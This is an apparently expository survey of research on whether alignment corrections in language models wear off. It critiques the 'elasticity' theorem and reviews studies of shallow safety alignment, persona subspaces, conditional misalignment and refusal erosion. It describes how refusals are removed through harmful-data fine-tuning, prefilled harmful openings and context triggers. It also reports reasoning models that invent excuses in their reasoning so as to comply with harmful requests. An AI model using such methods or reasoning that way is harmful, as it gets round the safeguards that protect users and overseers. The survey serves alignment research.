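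In this relation, the sizes of the datasets determine how unequal the changes are, but their direction depends on the content of the new data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of replies in the pretraining data are flattering, against 10% in the alignment data, and that there is nine times as much pretraining data. A model trained on both flatters in 55% of its replies. Suppose we then add a little fine-tuning data. If more than 55% of the new replies are flattering, the model moves towards its pretraining data, and $L_2$ rises nine times as fast as $L_1$ falls. If fewer than 55% are flattering, the model moves towards its alignment data and both changes reverse.

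### Where the direction comes from

To settle the direction, Ji and colleagues assume that the three datasets are independent and that the response weights in each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation, but the independence assumption matters more.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the weights of a response in the pretraining and alignment data, scaled so that each averages 1. If the new data are independent of both, then for large $k$

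$$\frac{dL_2}{dl}=\frac{1}{k+1}-\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{X_2}{kX_1+X_2}\right]\approx-\frac{\mathbb E[1/X_1]-1}{k}$$

The average of $1/X_1$ is greater than 1 whenever $X_1$ varies, so the loss on the alignment data falls, contrary to the theorem. Intuitively, unrelated data flatten a mixture that is almost entirely pretraining text, and a flatter mixture better fits anything that doesn't share pretraining's pattern. The published proof gets the opposite sign because it replaces $kx_1+x_2$ with $kx_1$ in a denominator, which drops a term slightly larger than the answer.

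Versions of the paper are also inconsistent with each other. In one, the two rates move in opposite directions, as above, but in another both rise, which the relation $\Delta L_2\approx-k\,\Delta L_1$ rules out.

A third wording of the theorem, on the Peking University project page, corrects the sign. It assumes that the pretraining corpus has three equal parts, that the alignment data resemble one part, and that the later fine-tuning data resemble another. Under those assumptions, the loss on the alignment data does rise. However, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the later data resemble an ordinary part of the pretraining corpus, and not the part that resembles the alignment data, adding them obviously moves the model back towards its pretraining mixture. The theorem would not cover later training on, for example, frank conversations.

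All three versions have a further problem: they describe a model trained on everything at once, which would hardly be aligned at all. With the flattery rates above and $k=1{,}000$, it would flatter in 59.95% of its replies instead of 60%, so there would be almost no correction to lose. Real models do behave differently after alignment training, because developers do that training last, without showing the model the pretraining data again. How quickly such a recent correction fades depends on the order of training, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

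None of this shows that models don't spring back. It does mean that the case for reversion has to rest on the experiments.

### Resistance: forwards and backwards along one run

To measure resistance, Ji and colleagues gave a pretrained model one pass of SFT, split into three equal parts, and saved a checkpoint after each part. They used each checkpoint to generate responses to held-out prompts. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's responses ("forward alignment"), trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's responses ("inverse alignment"), and compared the training losses.

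Going backwards gave a lower loss than going forwards in every comparison, across three models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B), three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards. The gap varied a lot, from 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama3-8B on Alpaca to 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

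All 27 results show the same pattern, but it isn't clear that pretraining explains it. Two other explanations seem at least as likely.

- Some text is easier to predict than other text. If the earlier checkpoint wrote shorter or more repetitive responses, any model would get a lower loss on them.
- The later checkpoint had already trained on everything the earlier one had seen, plus more. Going back meant returning to familiar material, whereas going forward meant learning from responses shaped by data the earlier checkpoint had never encountered.

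Ji and colleagues partly address the first explanation with a finer-grained experiment on Llama2-7B. It used KL divergence instead of loss, so the result should not depend on how predictable the text is. Between the first two checkpoints, the KL divergence was 0.280 going backwards and 0.457 going forwards. The second explanation still stands, because all the checkpoints lie on the SFT path and the training targets never include the pretrained model's own responses. The same asymmetry might appear along any training run, including one that made a model worse. A fairer test would compare two checkpoints given equal amounts of training on different data.

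### Rebound: undoing a correction with opposing data

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier scored the models' continuations. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of conversations labelled for safety, and a separate model scored the safety of the fine-tuned models' answers.

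Models with more positive training started out scoring better but declined faster, and after some negative training they scored worse than models with less positive training. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast early decline to rebound and the later slowdown to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained distribution.

They also counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-tuned model's KL divergence from its pretrained version down to 0.01.

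| Safe examples in the correction | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples needed, Llama2-7B | 961 | 844 | 801 | 729 |
| Unsafe examples needed, Gemma-2B | 923 | 853 | 709 | 598 |

Undoing a correction made with 1,000 examples took nearly 1,000 examples, but undoing one made with 10,000 took even fewer, by 24% for Llama2-7B and 35% for Gemma-2B. This is the most discouraging result in the paper for anyone hoping to make alignment last by doing more of the same fine-tuning.

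This result also goes beyond what a spring would do. A spring stretched further pulls back harder, but it still has to pass through every shorter length on the way, so (ignoring momentum) it can't overtake one that began closer to rest. If only a model's distance from its pretrained distribution mattered, the more heavily corrected models should have needed more unsafe data to reverse. Some other effect of the longer correction must have made them easier to reverse. The positive examples may also have taught the models the format. A model trained on 10,000 favourable film reviews can already write film reviews, so it only has to change the sentiment to write unfavourable ones. A control group trained on 10,000 neutral reviews would help to separate the two effects.

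The bigger limitation is that the negative data train the model directly against the correction, and almost any theory predicts that this will bring the old behaviour back. The experiment shows how little training it takes to reverse a correction on purpose, which matters a great deal for models with downloadable weights, but it doesn't test whether a correction wears off while the developer trains the model on mathematics.

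Ji and colleagues ran several variations and found rebound in all of them. They replaced SFT in the reversal stage with four preference-based methods, including DPO and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF). They also swapped the order, training on negative film reviews first and positive ones second. This swap rules out the idea that only good behaviour is fragile, but training on the second dataset again pushed the model directly back towards its starting point.

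### Model size and pretraining volume

Two trends are relevant to whether the problem will grow. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the correction faster at first and then more slowly. Among TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, those with more pretraining lost it faster at first. The same was true among earlier checkpoints, saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens.

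Ji and colleagues take the second trend as support for the theorem, but the theorem predicts the opposite. More pretraining data increase the *ratio* between the two changes, but they also make a fixed amount of new data change the model less. In the formulas, the loss on the alignment data rises in proportion to $1/k$. Going from 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens should therefore have made alignment wear off about a third more slowly.

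A simpler explanation of both trends is that better models learn faster from any data, including data that contradict their earlier training. If so, they should also need fewer examples to learn a correction, and scale would make alignment easier both to install and to remove. To show that scale specifically strengthens a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, one would need to compare how fast the model reverts with how fast it learns something unrelated.

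Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The largest, Qwen1.5 72B, also showed rebound, but that result comes from the film-review task. None had been through anything like the months of reinforcement learning used to train a current frontier model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

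Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiments on newer models and offered a different explanation. They start from the way SFT changes a model's outputs at each step. Let $S$ be the share of the model's responses that are aligned, $a_i$ the probability of response $i$ among the aligned ones, $b_i$ its probability among the rest, and $p_i$ its frequency in the new training data. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and no generalisation between prompts, a training step changes $S$ by an amount proportional to

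$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving}}\Big]$$

The sum $\sum a_i^2$ measures how narrow the aligned responses are. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten refusals. For a model that refuses 90% of the time and spreads its other responses evenly over ten possibilities, the rebound term is −0.89 with a single stock refusal and −0.08 with ten equally likely ones.

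Pretraining does not appear in this formula. The rebound term comes from how SFT ordinarily works: to make the training text more probable, it has to take probability away from whatever the model currently favours. If the new data matched the model's existing responses exactly, the driving term would cancel the rebound term and nothing would change. "Rebound force" is therefore a slightly misleading name, but the formula does show how a model could lose a correction quickly without being drawn to its pretrained state in particular.

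Huang and colleagues gave two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, some basic instruction tuning, then trained them on safe answers and afterwards on unsafe ones from BeaverTails. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level, regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. This replicates the main effect on newer models, but not Ji and colleagues' finding that longer corrective training wears off sooner.

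Models also rebounded from bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning, so such behaviour can be as shallow as good behaviour learned the same way. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice to produce emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example). A few training steps on good advice then removed most of it.

To test the role of narrowness, Huang and colleagues made four versions of a safety dataset from the same harmful prompts. One paired every prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Another used ten stock refusals, a third used full answers written by another model, and the last rewrote those answers in ten styles, from poetic to technical. When they compared equally safe models, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster. This fits the formula, but they call it consistency evidence because they can't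 measure the forces directly in a model of this size. It is also the most practical finding in this line of work, since a developer can vary the wording of a correction fairly easily.

### Returning to the old behaviour but not the old model

Elasticity implies that a model whose correction has failed is back where it began. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing models whose behaviour had returned to baseline and measuring how much probability they still gave to the text of the original correction. For Gemma-2-2B on BeaverTails, the average log-probability per token (higher means more likely) was −1.376 in the base model. In reversed models it was −1.152 if the correction had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. The reversal stage used similar conversations, which could account for some of the gap from the base model, but this less easily explains why the text was more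 likely after longer corrections.

The traces affected later training. When the researchers retrained the reversed models on the original data, those with longer first corrections relearned faster, even though all started from about the same score. The researchers call this rehearsal priming. It held for safety, film reviews and emergent misalignment. In the emergent misalignment case, a model that training on good advice seemed to have fixed began misbehaving again after a few steps of training on bad advice.

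These results are compatible with elasticity, as Huang and colleagues say. But they show that a pull towards pretraining can't fully explain the model's later behaviour, which depends on the path its training took as well as on its distance from where it began. They also strengthen the alternative explanation of the resistance experiment. If models relearn familiar material faster, a later checkpoint should easily learn to imitate an earlier one whose training data it has already seen.

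### Does ordinary data have the same effect?

So far, the second stage has nearly always contained the opposite of the correction. Huang and colleagues also ran the narrowness experiment with a harmless second stage, fine-tuning the safety-trained models on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Safety still declined, and it again declined faster after narrower corrections. This decline is much closer to the drift that elasticity should explain.

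The models had already been instruction-tuned on the same Alpaca data before the safety training. The harmless second stage therefore repeated what they had learned just before the safety training, which could have sped up the return to their earlier behaviour, according to the researchers' own account of rehearsal priming. The experiment would be more convincing with a dataset that the models had never seen.

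Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* by starting with models that their developers had already aligned. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. To measure the direction of drift as well as its size, they then computed each model's KL divergence from its pretrained version and from its aligned version.

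| Model | Examples chosen | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the examples that caused the most drift from the aligned version also left the model closest to the pretrained one. Forgetting in no particular direction would not obviously produce that pattern, so this is evidence that models revert under benign training. But after training on random examples, only the Qwen model was closer to its pretrained version than to its aligned one. The LLaMA model was still five times closer to its aligned version.

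Bach and colleagues interpret the pattern as elasticity. They also looked for elasticity in the weights by checking whether the largest gradients from individual examples pointed more strongly along the line between the aligned and pretrained weights. They found this in parts of the final layer, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but found no effect in the middle layers. They call these findings preliminary.

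The content of the data may explain the result. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, which the aligned models would have answered at much greater length. Learning to answer tersely removes a habit that post-training adds, and that alone could bring a model's output probabilities closer to those of its pretrained version. As in the theorem, the direction in which the model moves would then depend on the new text. A developer who trains on long, careful assistant replies might see much less reversion than one who trains on short answers written by people, even with the same model and number of examples.

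## What a correction changes inside the network

Huang and colleagues found that a model can return to its old behaviour and still carry traces of the correction. Conversely, a corrected model may behave well but still be disposed to behave in the old way under the right conditions. If so, bringing the old behaviour back should take much less training than teaching it from scratch. Researchers can't tell this from outputs alone, so they have looked inside the network, mostly at refusals of harmful requests, which are easy to recognise and count.

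### Shallow alignment

The best-known evidence that alignment training only suppresses comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models. For each of 330 harmful instructions, they took a harmful answer written by another model, fed it to both versions one token at a time, and measured how far their predictions differed at each position $k$:

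$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. If alignment training had changed how the model treats harmful content in general, $D_k$ would have stayed high throughout the answer.

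A shallow change is enough to pass an ordinary safety test, because the probability of an answer is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_{>1}\mid x,y_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero by making its opening words unlikely, without changing how the model would continue after them. The aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so alignment training only had to make them start one.

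Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods naturally produce this. People who write examples for SFT almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes it there. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. SFT pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The first word of a refusal, at a probability of 0.02, would get a push about 100 times as strong as a later word at 0.99.

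Their theorem assumes that later tokens become almost certain once the reply has begun. In the two Llama base models they measured, the average token probability rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. Later tokens must therefore still receive a fair amount of training signal. This makes the theorem a better explanation of why training favours the opening than of why the rest barely changes.

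Qi and colleagues also tested whether the opening tokens matter when a correction erodes. Fine-tuning the aligned Llama model to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty that kept mainly the first five tokens close to the aligned model's predictions, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurement, because it shows that protecting the opening protects the behaviour. (The PEARL method, covered later, builds on shallow alignment.)

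They also made the alignment deeper by training the model on 256 harmful requests, with some replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. The model then diverged more from the base model at later token positions. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% of the time afterwards.

### What later work confirmed and revised

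Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that refusals collapsed once a harmful answer was under way in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust but still refused less than a quarter of the time after a longer harmful opening. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described shallow alignment as the known condition of current models.

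However, how far the correction extends into a model's output depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* trained a model to assess the request before answering, and the effect of training then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. A developer who measures only the first few tokens of such a model's output would miss most of the correction.

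*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.001% of the total or less, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal, and left most general abilities intact. Removing weights found using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights.

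In base models, the researchers could not separate harmful from useful abilities nearly as well. Among successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, a separation that didn't depend on refusal first appeared at the DPO stage. Alignment training therefore seems to reorganise the machinery behind harmful answers as well as adding a refusal in front of it. (Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general.)

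For refusals, most of the underlying knowledge survives this reorganisation. After losing these weights, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. The recovery was incomplete, since some restored answers had the form of harmful content but no usable substance. The claim that "only the first few tokens change" is therefore too strong for refusals.

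### The persona-subspace study

A model may be able to do harm without tending to do it. Emergent misalignment is closer to a tendency, because the misbehaviour spreads well beyond the subject of the bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, independent researcher Nadaf (2026) asked whether the structure behind this broad misbehaviour exists before the bad training begins.

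The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. As it processes text, the model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. These numbers are activations, which change with the input, unlike weights. Nadaf looked for directions in this 5,120-dimensional space that represent what sort of person is speaking:

1. The model answered a question under a neutral instruction, which fixed the text of the answer.
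2. It then processed that same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged over the answer. The words were identical, so the difference had to come from the description of the speaker.
4. Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), then kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each field.

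The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways. About 82% of the shared structure lay outside a matching structure for writing style, so the shared structure reflects more than a difference in tone.

For the main experiments, Nadaf built a version of the subspace at three middle layers. In the fine-tuning experiments, Nadaf trained on bad advice in a single field, then used a judge model to score answers to questions outside it.

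| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the activations of a model never trained on bad advice | up to 45.4% |

Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the 0.0% reflects how fine-tuning had changed the weights. Removing the subspace only while the fine-tuned model was answering cut misalignment by just 36%. The subspace therefore seems necessary for the disposition to form, but much of the disposition may later be expressed without it. Filtering out weight updates along the subspace had almost no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without the filter). The bad training evidently changes other weights, which then affect behaviour through the persona directions.

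The prevention had a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving bad advice in the field it was trained on. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would have lowered it. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to take on any character, and did not run the test that might have distinguished the two. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning, and their models still learned the narrow behaviour, so this drawback may be avoidable.

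### Telling removal from suppression

Nadaf next tried to remove the disposition by editing weights, without further training. None of three edits worked.

- One removed a general lean towards misalignment while trying to spare the model's ability to write villains. The ability to write villains fell by more than the lean did, although the difference was within the noise.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that bad advice had produced in three already misaligned models. The component made up only about 0.3% of those changes, and misalignment barely moved.
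- The last stopped six weight matrices from writing to the persona subspace, in a model that had never been trained on bad advice.

Nadaf used the last edit to develop a test of whether an edit has removed the misaligned disposition or only suppressed it. The test adds the persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses and measures a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The onset dose is the smallest one that raises the margin by 4 above its value without injection. If the edit has removed the disposition, the onset dose should be larger, or the margin should rise less with each increase in dose. If the edit has only suppressed it, the same dose should have the same effect as before.

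The original and edited models had the same onset dose, 0.15, where a dose of 1 would be as large as a typical activation. The edited model responded slightly more strongly, with a slope 1.21 times the original's. A random direction never reached onset. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the persona direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

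The test is better than checking whether a model behaves well on ordinary prompts, but here it was a weak trial of removal. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, so it's no surprise that the other 90 still supplied the persona direction. The injection also bypasses the edited matrices, so it tests whether the rest of the network still responds to the direction, which editing those matrices was unlikely to change. Reaching onset also doesn't mean that the model misbehaves. In the earlier injection experiment, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.15.

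All three failed edits converted activation directions into weight directions in the same crude way, so the failures are not independent evidence. Nadaf identified another set of weight directions, where the bad training concentrates its changes, but never tried editing them after training. The failures rule out one method of removal, but a better one may exist.

Nadaf also reports that the disposition returned in the edited model when a trigger prompt presented bad behaviour as expected. This is the least secure result in the study. Nadaf writes in the main text that the margin rose above the onset threshold, but writes in an appendix that it rose without crossing the threshold. The measurement compared the probabilities of prepared answers, and nobody scored misbehaviour that the model produced itself.

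In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for triggers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which made the models broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the bad training data. This is context-bound suppression, produced by the kind of output-level correction a developer might use. But the weights did not change between the two kinds of test, so the result doesn't show that the correction would wear off with more training.

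Nadaf's single-author study covers one model and one fine-tuning method (LoRA). The model had already been post-trained, so the persona subspace may come from post-training rather than pretraining. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) is the nearest independent check and covers other sizes of Qwen2.5. Removing a persona direction reduced misalignment in one model from 21% to 10%. But steering *away* from the direction during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while random steering did not raise it. By their account, training compensates for the steering, so trying to prevent a disposition can strengthen it.

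Drake and Eberstadt also compared drift back towards the base model with strengthening of the persona direction, two changes that could look the same from outside. The drift was large, but only the strengthening was specific to misalignment. They don't claim that this settles the matter in general, but it suggests that a model can move a long way back towards its pretrained state without becoming misaligned, which the elasticity account doesn't predict.

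### Does surviving machinery mean the behaviour will return?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely without eliminating the ability, which can therefore "reemerge given an appropriate trigger". That is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the behaviour will return as training continues.

Almost any useful model keeps the ability to behave badly, including models whose corrections last. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text about an invented medical world. Some models saw text about what each drug does, but none explaining how to cause a given harm. They still worked out the harmful answers and gave them in 30.6% of tests that supplied the start of a reply. Removing all information about harmful outcomes from the training text nearly eliminated these answers,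 but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. If useful knowledge is enough to produce the ability, finding it in a corrected model is weak evidence about whether the correction will erode.

The mechanisms for good behaviour survive too. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use activations from the middle of a harmful answer to identify it as harmful with over 99.5% accuracy, and a defence built on this signal kept working after further fine-tuning. If the survival of a mechanism meant that its behaviour would return, we would also expect a model whose refusals had eroded to start refusing again.

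So the old behaviour returns only if later training pushes the model towards it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested this with harmless data and found that fine-tuning weakened refusals only when the examples pushed the model far enough from refusing towards complying and the model couldn't fit them by learning some narrow surface feature instead. Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since shallowness alone didn't determine how much the correction eroded. The correction was shallow in both Llama and Gemma, but fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, database queries and school maths raised Llama's rate of harmful replies to 23.4%, 15.4% and 3.3% respectively, and Gemma's only to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

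Later training can bring back the old behaviour without targeting it. Training on dialogue summaries, for example, doesn't reward helping with a crime. But if a correction depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, any update that disturbs those tokens can expose behaviour close to the base model's. Forgetting the correction would then be enough to make the model revert, without any pull from pretraining. When later training does target the old behaviour, the model can revert very quickly. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with harmful examples, the aligned Llama model went from 1.5% harmful replies to 87.9% in six training steps.

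## What ordinary further training does to a model's refusals

Training on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals within a few steps. Responsible developers have no reason to do that, but they often train a released, aligned model on something useful, such as mathematics, code or medical questions. Several groups have tested models after this kind of training, and most found that they refuse harmful requests less often than before, though the size of the drop varies greatly.

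### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst grade, compared with 1.8% for the original model. The original model was tested with different standing instructions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

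Higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to worsen the damage, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca cut the rate to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 did no better. Both models seemed to weaken most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, whichever harmless dataset they trained on. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not settle which was responsible.

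### Reasoning out of a refusal

Both of those models are now obsolete, and much further training today aims to improve reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on material such as maths, code and science problems. Three were versions of s1.1, which was trained by SFT on only 1,000 worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek made two by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The others included models from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Yong and Bach classify two of the nine as trained by reinforcement learning alone.

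On 313 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the reasoning models gave harmful answers 60–95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the ordinary models used for comparison.

In 20–60% of these failures, the chain of thought contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, an excuse for helping that the user never offered, such as that the user worked in security or was writing a story. A GPT-5 judge identified these excuses, with 94% precision and 93% recall on 250 hand-labelled cases.

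The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model identified the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought. Three of the models were right 95–99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether each prompt was safe. The models had probably not copied their excuses from training data, since a search of s1.1's data found none of the usual phrases.

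To explain this, Yong and Bach looked for directions in the activations, much as Nadaf did for personas. One direction tracked compliance and another tracked how harmful the model took the request to be. At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored high on compliance, whereas the Qwen model it was trained from scored very low. The excuses then raised compliance further. In 102 hand-labelled cases, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, keeping the preceding text the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either. Adding the harmfulness direction back after an excuse restored many refusals.

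This is good evidence that excuses affect what s1.1-7B does next, but it's less clear that they are the main reason reasoning models stop refusing. At least 40% of the harmful answers came without an excuse, and compliance was already high before the reasoning began. However, Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when forced to skip the chain of thought, which would be surprising if the excuses were only a by-product.

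Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained from the original Qwen model. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning scores. About 37% of its safe answers still contained excuses for complying, but it refused anyway. Because they started from the original model, the experiment shows how to prevent the loss of refusals but not how to restore them in a model that has already lost them.

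Fifty examples had a far larger effect here than 1,000 had on GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because the fifty included reasoning and so trained the part of the reply where the failure occurs. The models and data differ too much to be sure.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about RLVR, that it can improve reasoning while keeping guardrails intact. The paper offers a theorem and experiments in support.

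The theorem starts from the KL-penalised optimum described earlier. Suppose the model answers a prompt by choosing among possible paths $r$. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that a path earns the reward, $s(r)$ the chance that it is safe, and $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$. Training changes the average safety on that prompt by

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

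Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an equality. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Otherwise, the change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the model has moved.

That worst-case bound is too loose to be very reassuring. If training raises the share of problems a model solves from half to all, the bound is 1, which allows safety to fall from 100% to zero.

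So the argument depends on the independence condition, which fails wherever refusing lowers the reward. For example, if a model initially refuses a prompt 90% of the time, $\beta=0.5$, and the grader gives 1 for any attempt and 0 for a refusal, then at the optimum the model refuses only 55% of the time.

A maths dataset contains no harmful requests, and if the reward is zero outside maths, the formula predicts no change in how the model responds to them. But like the earlier formula, it treats every prompt separately, so maths training might still weaken refusals through the shared weights.

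Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, with the models they started from on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. According to an automatic classifier, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by an average of 24.8 points after SFT.

The RLVR average combines two different situations, however. Three of the six runs started from base models, which had no alignment training to lose. The table separates them, using the published results and weighting each dataset by its number of prompts. (GRPO and REINFORCE++ are two reinforcement learning algorithms.)

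| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR on maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
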